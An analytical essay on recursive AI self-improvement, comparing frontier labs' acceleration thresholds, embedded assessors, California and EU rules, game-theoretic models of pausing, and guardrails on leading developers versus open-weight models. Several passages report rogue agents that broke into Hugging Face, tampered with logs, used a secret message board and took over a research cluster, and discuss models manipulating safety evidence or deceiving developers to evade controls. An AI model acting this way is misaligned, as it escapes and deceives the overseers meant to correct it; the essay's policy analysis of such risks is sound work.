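| Anthropic | Replaces all its researchers and research engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the normal rate, observed or expected | Security research, full logging, alignment tests and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI (Critical) | A superhuman research-scientist agent | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
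| Google DeepMind | Replaces any team working on AI, at similar cost | "Substantially" faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

Anthropic would act earliest but doesn't promise to stop. OpenAI promises to stop, but only at a level so high that its Critical acceleration test might not require anything of a company whose models were improving three times as fast as in 2024. Google DeepMind gives no number for its acceleration level, so it would be hard to avoid on a technicality, but people could easily disagree about whether it had been reached. Each company decides for itself whether it has reached its level.

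Anthropic has a stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Developers past the threshold should make a strong argument that nobody, not even a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal their models to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. They should also show that insiders with full access, including the chief executive, couldn't do so, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic warns that AI systems may by then have produced much of the evidence about their own safety, and wants developers to consider carefully whether the systems have manipulated it.

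Anthropic's earlier policy made such a commitment, regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic dropped it, arguing that if careful developers stop and others go on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. A similar clause in OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

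### Criticism of OpenAI's threshold

The LessWrong essay's main criticism is that the Critical level comes too late. If "several months" means six, a company running at five times the 2024 pace would make two and a half years of progress before the second test applied. The essay estimates about three years and says the pace is unlikely to stay at five times for long. The first test would not apply any earlier, because it requires a model that already does research better than the best people.

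OpenAI also doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or say how many months "several" is. Even good measurements are imprecise. The research group Epoch's highest estimate of how quickly pre-training algorithms become more efficient is about three times its lowest. The essay suggests that a fivefold acceleration might go undetected within that uncertainty, which is slightly overstated because five is more than three. However, much of the recent progress has come from post-training, which researchers measure less well.

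Another problem is that no outside organisation evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, the only category tracked by the framework without an outside evaluator. OpenAI did bring in outside organisations to test biological and cyber risks and whether the model hid its abilities.

As an alternative, the essay proposes that developers halt when models can complete tasks that take people two months, as measured by METR's time horizon and judged by an independent body. A good researcher working without AI needs roughly two months to write a paper that a leading conference accepts. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from the twelve hours of early 2026, it will reach two working months, or about 330 hours, around autumn 2027. A commenter wanted to stop immediately. The author agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future threshold was politically easier to accept.

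The proposal is much easier to check than OpenAI's wording, but it may not track how much a model can speed up research. METR's horizon is most reliable for well-specified tasks, and models have been weaker at the judgement that research also needs. A model could pass the two-month mark and still choose poor experiments, while thousands of copies of a model that falls short of it could speed up research a great deal.

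### Why researchers disagree about red lines

The same difficulty came up repeatedly in interviews with AI researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held in August and September 2025 with the 25 people who agreed, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

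The interviewees were split on whether regulators should set red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Almost all favoured some form of transparency. The interviews can't show how common each opinion is in the field, because few of those invited took part, ten participants came through recommendations and personal contacts, and one researcher developed the categories alone, with Claude sorting participants into positions for the charts. The interviews are more useful for the reasons participants gave for their views.

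Several participants found "autonomous self-improvement" hard to measure. AI already helps with so much of the work that it is unclear where self-improvement begins, and one participant remarked that any AI involves "some intelligence and a compiler optimization". A regulator could choose a definite threshold, such as a benchmark score, but a system might reach that score without starting a self-improvement loop, or start one at a lower score. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit thought any red line would involve this conflict between being definite and capturing what it is meant to capture.

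Others worried about enforcement. One researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and some thought it would need authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Timing is also difficult, because a red line can be set so early that it blocks useful work or too late to help. Another company researcher thought AI might pass a near-term threshold without much happening, which would make the threshold look silly. A former company researcher was more favourable, calling a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule can't be adapted to circumstances, but this also prevents people from arguing their way around it.

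Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, and often brought it up unprompted. They suggested mandatory reports on how far companies had automated research, and more insight into models that companies use only internally. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most advanced coding and research systems for themselves, so without such measures the public would see less as the systems improved. But information only helps if someone is ready to act on it. A regulator told of very fast progress still has to decide how fast is too fast, which red lines were supposed to settle beforehand.

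### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

Anthropic provided the first real test of such a threshold in November 2026. The public version of its August risk report had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

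METR read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private version's figures and thought the public version had understated it. Still, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by July.

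Risk can be low even when the threshold has been crossed, because the threshold measures how fast models are improving and can provide a warning before any existing model is capable of causing a catastrophe. Before METR agreed on the level of risk, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, had found that Anthropic didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

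Writing in a personal capacity the day after the review appeared, Cotra went further than her METR colleagues. She concluded from METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace that the company had already crossed the threshold. She considered the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and much bigger news than the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic changed its position within about two weeks in documents for its share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude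 Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

Judging by expectation makes sense for a process that may speed up, because a benchmark trend shows a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waits for proof will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing forecasts for future models, among other things. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

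Reaching the threshold hasn't visibly stopped anything. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would report further. It had already begun part of the response, announcing in April that it had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects. The most relevant measure against rogue RSI is a state the company calls "eyes on everything", in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It would also search for training data or processes that conflict with the published principles meant to shape its models. These searches could find an unapproved training run, or a model passing on an unapproved trait, if the AI doing the searching was reliable.

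Anthropic has also revised the threshold itself. In April it reworded the threshold, saying this did not significantly change the policy, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists another update to the threshold since the previous report. The April wording fixed a real problem by defining "double the rate of progress" more clearly. But Anthropic writes the threshold, revises it and judges whether it has been met, and Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the company's admission that confidently ruling out a crossing is "becoming increasingly difficult".

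Still, Anthropic published an awkward conclusion in the middle of a share sale. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, changed his mind. His *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose.

### Assessors inside the company

An outside judge needs to see the evidence and be free to describe it, and METR's terms with Anthropic have improved in both respects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions. For the two November publications, Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removal and whether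 the missing material mattered to a finding.

METR also had much wider access for the November work, which drew on interviews and internal data about unreleased models, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR didn't ask for or receive direct access to the unreleased models, so it was checking Anthropic's records rather than repeating the company's tests.

In October Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. Six METR staff now have access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the research AI does,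 how well people oversee the agents and how compute is allocated.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The arrangement would answer the LessWrong essay's complaint about outside evaluation if at least one of the four is free to judge self-improvement.

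Limits on publication matter more as research speeds up. At twice the normal pace, a three-month delay hides six months of ordinary progress. Redactions can remove the reasons for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place, so other experts have to trust the assessor and can't find the assessor's mistakes. A government body with security clearance could read what the public can't, but under these arrangements the company decides who gets access. The assessors can raise an alarm but have no power to stop a training run.

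### Which duties bind

Anthropic's website describes its policy as "a voluntary framework", and the embedded assessors are there by agreement. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI of every kind.) Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

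California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks. They may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

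This law may not cover a company's most ambitious promises. Anthropic says in a footnote to its policy that it handles requirements such as California's in separate compliance frameworks. The state can then enforce only the promises in those frameworks, which may differ from those in the policy that most people read.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under SB 53, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. An incident that hurts nobody can still count if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, but the deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that openly started its own training run on company chips and hurt nobody would probably not qualify. This is a serious gap for rogue RSI, because the best time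 to stop a self-improvement loop is before it has harmed anyone.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A company can show that it complies by signing and following the Act's voluntary code of practice, or by other means.

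The code covers self-improvement in more detail than the Californian law does. Signatories must always assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the code lists self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible causes. They must also report a serious security breach within five days, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. The weakness is that the Act may not cover a model used only inside the company, because it applies mainly to models put on the European market. However, the code asks signatories to assess risks during development as well.

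Neither law requires a company to get permission before it starts a self-improving loop, and holding back a model when something looks wrong is mostly voluntary for now. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the size of the risk depends on choices, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model in such cases.

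### Slowing down together

Anthropic thinks it would probably be good to slow AI development if there were an effective way to do so. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says it wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, and expects that it would slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, but the proposal is more conditional than that.

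A single company could pause immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change who was in the lead. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree beforehand on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Governments have built systems like this for weapons, such as the treaty banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but these took decades to develop and Anthropic doesn't expect to have that long.

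Agreeing on when to end a pause may be as hard as verifying the pause. Conitzer describes an October 2026 event at which a working group tried to list conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense. One member declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, including fixing weaknesses in computer security, fully understanding how to align more advanced AI, and making sure it didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks they disagreed so widely because they had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, others imagined an AI that ran factories and robots, and others imagined an AI whose thinking people could no longer follow. A condition sufficient for the first outcome would do little about the third.

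OpenAI has suggested limiting capability instead. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit in stages as they show that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Its advantage over a pause is that work can continue below the limit. The limit also applies however a model was produced, so nobody has to decide whether the process counts as self-improvement.

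The developers would need a common measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity. This shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words in a passage probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4. A score of 4 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower scores, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Developers can calculate the score with little computation, and before a model has learned to do any particular job.

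Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially relevant to RSI. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward predicting text, so a developer could use it to make a model much better at research while keeping perplexity just above the limit. Better scaffolding would have the same effect. A perplexity limit might therefore restrain pre-training but still let a self-improving loop continue in several other ways. Combining the limit with tests of research ability would help, but would bring back the arguments about which tests to use.

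### When each company watches the other

People often describe the race to RSI as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off holding back but each party does better by going ahead. Conitzer, a game theorist, tested this with a simple model of two companies, A and B. A company that starts RSI gains a benefit of 1 for itself but causes expected damage r to both companies. If both start and the risks add up, each suffers expected damage of 2r. These are the results for company A, and company B's are the same with the roles reversed.

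| | B starts RSI | B holds off |
|---|---|---|
| A starts RSI | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| A holds off | −r | 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 − r by starting. If r is below 1, A starts, and so does B. When r is 1/4, each ends up with 1/2, so from their own point of view they are right to start. When r is 3/4, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each ends up with −1/2 although both could have had 0 by holding off. When r is 3/2, starting is bad even for a company that cares only about itself, so neither starts.

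The risks from two loops may not add together, though. Perhaps RSI is either safe or disastrous whoever starts it, and nobody knows which. Then a second loop adds no danger, and the top left entry in the table becomes 1 − r. With r at 3/2, A does best by holding off if B holds off. If B starts, A does best by starting too, since A faces the same risk either way and gets the benefit only by starting. It is therefore stable for both to hold off or for both to start. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

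Conitzer prefers to compare it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles and the house is flammable, everything burns, so the other loses nothing by lighting some too. It would be odd if both lit candles, but they might if they had always used tiny ones and the shops suddenly sold only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pressing ahead.

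Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two versions. The middle row below shows the case where a second loop adds half as much risk as the first.

| How much risk a second loop adds | Both start and both gain | Both start and both lose (Prisoner's Dilemma) | Both start or both hold off (Stag Hunt) | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the first | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | never | r above 1 |
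| Half as much | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
| None | r below 1 | never | r above 1 | never |

In a Stag Hunt, verification can be enough, because a company that is fairly sure the others are holding off has no reason to start. If r is 3/2 and a second loop adds no risk, a company that starts loses 1/2 whatever the other does, while one that holds off loses 3/2 if the other starts and nothing otherwise. It should hold off only if it puts the chance of the other starting below one in three. Anthropic's conditional promise fits this situation best, and inspectors with good access could give companies the assurance they need to hold off.

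The model leaves a lot out. In reality, there are more than two developers, they expect different benefits, and they build up to RSI through many small steps rather than a single decision. Conitzer notes that people could turn this gradual process into a clear decision by defining a red line, so even a crude threshold has some value.

The companies may also disagree about r. A company that thinks r is below 1 will want to start RSI regardless of what the others do, and inspectors can only report that it has started. Deterring it requires a penalty, which at an r of 3/4 would have to exceed a quarter of the benefit the company expects from RSI. Fortune put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June, while California's maximum fine is $1 million and doesn't apply to starting an RSI loop.

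## Guardrails on a leading developer compared with relying on open-source models

A regulator or auditor can restrain RSI only where there is an organisation to inspect, fine or take to court. Some people would rather not depend on a handful of companies and the officials who watch them, so they look to open-source models for protection. Nearly all of these are really open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows that none of sixteen notable releases came with the training-data information that the usual definition of open source requires.

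People mean two things by relying on open-source models. Some expect wide distribution to keep any rogue system or overbearing company in check, because many others will have strong models too. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, applies this view to recursive self-improvement itself, which he wants to "open up and democratize" as much as possible (thread reproduced in Willison, 2026). Others want an alternative in case governments restrict the leading developers. A business can switch for that reason without believing that open-weight models make anyone safer.

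### Why the two kinds of protection differ

The argument that guardrails on a leading developer offer a different kind of protection runs as follows:

1. The first system able to close the loop will probably be at a leading developer.
2. There, one organisation holds the weights, the chips and the logs, so a guardrail has something to act on.
3. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, monitor every copy or prevent people from retraining them.
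4. Guardrails on a leading developer can therefore prevent or stop a loop, while open-weight models mostly help people deal with its effects.

Different people have argued for each premise, but the argument as a whole is a reconstruction and should not be attributed to any of them.

Kokotajlo's focus on companies that have both the best models and the most chips supports the first premise. Field and colleagues asked researchers whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. Participants in twelve interviews said companies would keep them internal because a release would help competitors, and in ten because chips are scarce. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which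 case a company would be foolish to sell it to customers. But participants in ten interviews said companies also have to show investors some revenue, which favors release.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives another reason to expect the leading companies to reach recursive self-improvement first. He argues that nearly all important progress in algorithms now happens inside those companies, and that they "have stopped publishing their advances", so open models should fall further behind. The post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes this passage to criticize forecasters for dismissing open models too quickly.

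One danger that Clymer and colleagues describe illustrates the second premise. In it, agents write malware that spreads through a developer's infrastructure and scales up harmful abilities on the developer's own servers. This would be very bad, but the developer could switch those servers off. Courts can also act on a company. Liu reports that on 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, asking a Californian court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and it may be right, but it would have to obey any order the court issued. An order addressed to everyone who had ever downloaded an open-source model would achieve very little.

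The third premise is the hardest to dispute. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for a path between fully open and fully closed models, but accept that nobody can recall released weights and that users can get around built-in safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* likewise concludes that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates an irreversible risk of misuse.

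Closed models are far from secure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least patch these jailbreaks.

The developer also can't take a released model back when new training methods appear. People can apply those methods to the old weights, so the model may later do things that no test on the day of release could have revealed. The developer therefore has to decide whether to release the model without being able to measure all the abilities it may gain.

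### The current gap

Open-weight models are months behind closed models, not the years that would make the first premise safe. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does much the same with its capabilities index, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for hacking skills. AISI ran its own hacking tests. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.

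| Source | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General ability of Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
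| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that public benchmarks overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers have tuned their models to those benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also gave a less favourable assessment than the headline figures might suggest. It judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Interconnects expects that open models won't keep up in every area.

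All of these comparisons use released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the private model is what matters for RSI. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a public gap of three months means an actual gap of five.

Even with these corrections, the gap is short. If in January a leading developer built an AI that could improve itself, someone might be able to download a model of similar ability before the end of the year. Guardrails on the leader would have provided only a few months of protection, unless the leader's advantage grew.

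### If the leader speeds up

Suppose open-weight models trail the leader by six months, and the leader then doubles its pace while theirs stays the same. Over the next year, the leader makes 24 months of normal progress and open-weight models make 12, so the gap grows to 6 + 24 − 12 = 18 months.

Raschka's method would give a much smaller figure. At the end of that year, open models are six months of normal progress past the leader's starting point. The leader covered that distance in three months, so it reached the open models' current score nine months ago, and the published gap would be nine months. At their own pace, open developers would need 18 months to reach the leader's current level. Any measurement that looks back in this way understates the gap while a leader is accelerating.

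The example assumes that none of the leader's progress leaks to open developers. In practice, researchers publish some papers, change jobs and talk to their friends, and developers train models on the output of better ones. The table shows what happens if some share of the leader's extra 12 months of progress reaches open developers within the year.

| Share of the extra progress that leaks | Progress of open models in the year | Gap after the year |
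|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 18 months |
| A quarter | 15 months | 15 months |
| Half | 18 months | 12 months |
| All | 24 months | 6 months |

The result also depends on how much the leader speeds up. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.3 to 3 times the normal pace. Without leaks, the gap would be about 10 months at the low end and about 30 months at the high end.

So far there is little sign of the gap widening like this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025, the month Anthropic's faster pace began by METR's measurement. If open developers had stayed at the old pace, the lag should have grown to about eight months by November 2026. When Kimi's weights came out that month, Raschka put the lag at 64 days. The two measurements use different indexes, so the comparison is rough, but that probably doesn't explain a nearly fourfold difference.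 Either open developers have sped up too, or a lot is leaking, or the benchmarks miss much of what the leaders have gained.

Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The best closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so open models would catch up in about eleven months if both trends held. But METR estimates that the task length for leading models doubles roughly every four months. With that figure instead of 5.5 months, catching up would take more than ten years. The forecast is too sensitive to this one input to deserve much weight.

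Leaks might also become less useful. Field and colleagues quote a researcher who expects companies to keep their largest model private and sell smaller ones distilled from it, partly to stop outsiders from copying the large one. Imitators could then learn only from the weaker models. But three participants doubted that companies could keep their secrets, given espionage, staff turnover and the chance that others make the same discoveries independently.

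The first premise seems likely to be true, because the leaders have more chips and can use their best models before anyone else. It is much less clear that their lead will last long enough for guardrails on them alone to work.

### Self-improvement on downloaded weights

Someone will probably try to run a self-improving loop on a downloaded model as soon as one looks capable of it. Running the agents is cheap. AISI estimated that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small company can also afford to change the scaffolding or fine-tune the model, but not to do a full training run for a new one. When Conitzer had a commercial system train a small language model, he took some comfort in how much scale matters, since ordinary users don't have it.

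Organisations with more money are not so limited. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. For Grok 4, a closed model released six months earlier that scored about the same, it estimates 5 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many, but labels that figure speculative. If a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training Kimi K2.5 once would take 460 chip-years, or 1,000 chips for five and a half months. If experiments need nine times as much compute as the final run, the total rises to 4,600 chip-years. A hobbyist couldn't come close to affording this, but many large companies and most governments could.

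They would also need a model that can do the research, since people did most of it for Kimi K2.5. But once such a model is available for download, the number of groups that could run a loop goes from a few to perhaps hundreds. If each group independently has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its loop, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with five groups and about 63% with 100.

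This calculation is too pessimistic about small groups, because one with a thousandth of the leader's chips would presumably have a much weaker system to lose control of, and the others might contain it. But some of the 100 groups would not be careful at all, which makes the calculation too optimistic about them. A self-improvement loop at any of these groups would become rogue once the group could no longer stop it, and the model's original developer could do little to help.

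### Theft and self-reporting

A developer that keeps its weights private can still have them stolen. Many guardrails on the company would then have no effect on the stolen copy, and anyone the thief shared it with could use the model much as if it were open. But a developer can reduce the chance of theft, whereas releasing the weights makes distribution certain. A government that stole a leading model would also have strong reason to keep it to itself, so the theft might add only one group able to run a self-improvement loop, rather than a hundred.

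Self-reporting is a more damaging objection because it challenges the second premise. A guardrail may have something to act on and still not act. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan and Sam Manning complain that companies have often not deployed their safeguards internally. Both helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* with senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, so they are not hostile outsiders. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to interfere with logs, as Painter told the Senate, so even an honest company can be working from bad records.

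Embedded assessors and tamper-proof copies of the logs would help with this. With downloaded models, there is often no log to demand and nobody in particular to ask. The objection is therefore a strong reason to put company guardrails under outside control, but it doesn't make open-weight models easier to supervise.

### Concentration of power

Advocates of open models don't want a handful of companies to control everybody else. That is a better argument for open models than ease of control, which few advocates claim. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says Mozilla exists because one company tried to control access to the web, and he thinks the same thing is happening with AI. He cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. He also cites farmers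 in East Africa who photograph a diseased cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. No supplier can withdraw these models or raise the price, and the users didn't need anybody's permission.

RSI would make the worry about power far more serious. Six of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed raised it, and one feared that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. Such a company might obey every technical guardrail, with valid approval, full logs and a working off switch for its self-improvement loop, but the people controlling these safeguards would be the ones everyone else had reason to fear.

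Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement down, but for those who do, he suggests that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. He thinks this would prevent a dangerous imbalance of power and that "by definition" the frontier would not advance. The second claim is wrong. Suppose company A has the best model and B is just behind. A stops, and B uses A's model to build a better one. B is now the leader and has to stop, while A can start again, so the frontier keeps advancing as the two companies take turns leading.

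That might still be better than one company pulling far ahead, which is Howard's main concern. But his rule would itself be a guardrail on a leading developer. Somebody would have to check what the company did with its own model on its own chips, using the same records that any other guardrail needs. The rule also wouldn't require open weights, since A could give B access through its servers and still be able to cut off misuse. Many of the benefits of spreading access are available without releasing weights.

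A company that provides access to its AI models can later refuse it, perhaps to the people trying to limit the company's power. This risk is the best reason to want capable open-weight models to exist. Guardrails on a leading developer don't address it unless people outside the company have real authority over those guardrails.

### Scrutiny and defence

Open weights also let outsiders examine a model directly. AISI says that some safety research, including some of its own, needs access to the weights. But the developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether an earlier model passed on something undesirable through it.

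The July break-in is evidence that open models can be useful for defense. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against OpenAI's rogue agents. Being able to run the model on its own computers put the company in a better position to respond, as advocates of wide distribution would predict. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

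Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told reporters that this was overstated. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 had refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals makes it dangerous but may also make it convenient for defenders, who often have to handle malicious code.

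Neither of them is discussing what happens inside a developer, where wide distribution has clear limits. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face only after the agents had reached Hugging Face. It could not have revealed the message board the agents had been using for two months, or their takeover of a research cluster at OpenAI. If they had used that cluster to train a successor, no number of open-weight models elsewhere would have stopped them.

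| Danger | Guardrails on a leading developer | Widely available open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents start a secret training run | Can block or stop it | Have no effect until the results reach outsiders |
| Agents attack other organisations | Can contain them if the company notices | Help the victims investigate and repair the damage |
| A company uses its lead to dominate others | Help only if outsiders enforce them | Provide an alternative that is months behind |
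| Someone runs a loop on downloaded weights | Come too late | Make the loop possible, and also help defenders |

### Restricting the leaders

Anthropic worries that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Two senators made a similar point about China at the September hearing. Gary Peters said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", and Joni Ernst doubted that China would pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego found it odd to assume that a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy.

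Gallego is probably right that the Chinese government would not tolerate a loss of control if it saw one coming, but its present rules might not prevent one. Graham Webster of Stanford University says these rules are aimed more at political content and social stability than at catastrophic misuse. Xi Jinping has backed open-weight models while calling for "human control" over AI.

The objection works well against stopping a single leader, but less well against guardrails that slow it slightly. If the leader is three months ahead and stops, others catch up in three months. If guardrails make it 10% slower than its competitors, its lead lasts two and a half years. The lead would last longer if the competitors partly depend on copying the leader, because its delays would slow them too. Guardrails that halved its pace would use up the lead in six months, so it matters a great deal how much each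 measure slows the leader.

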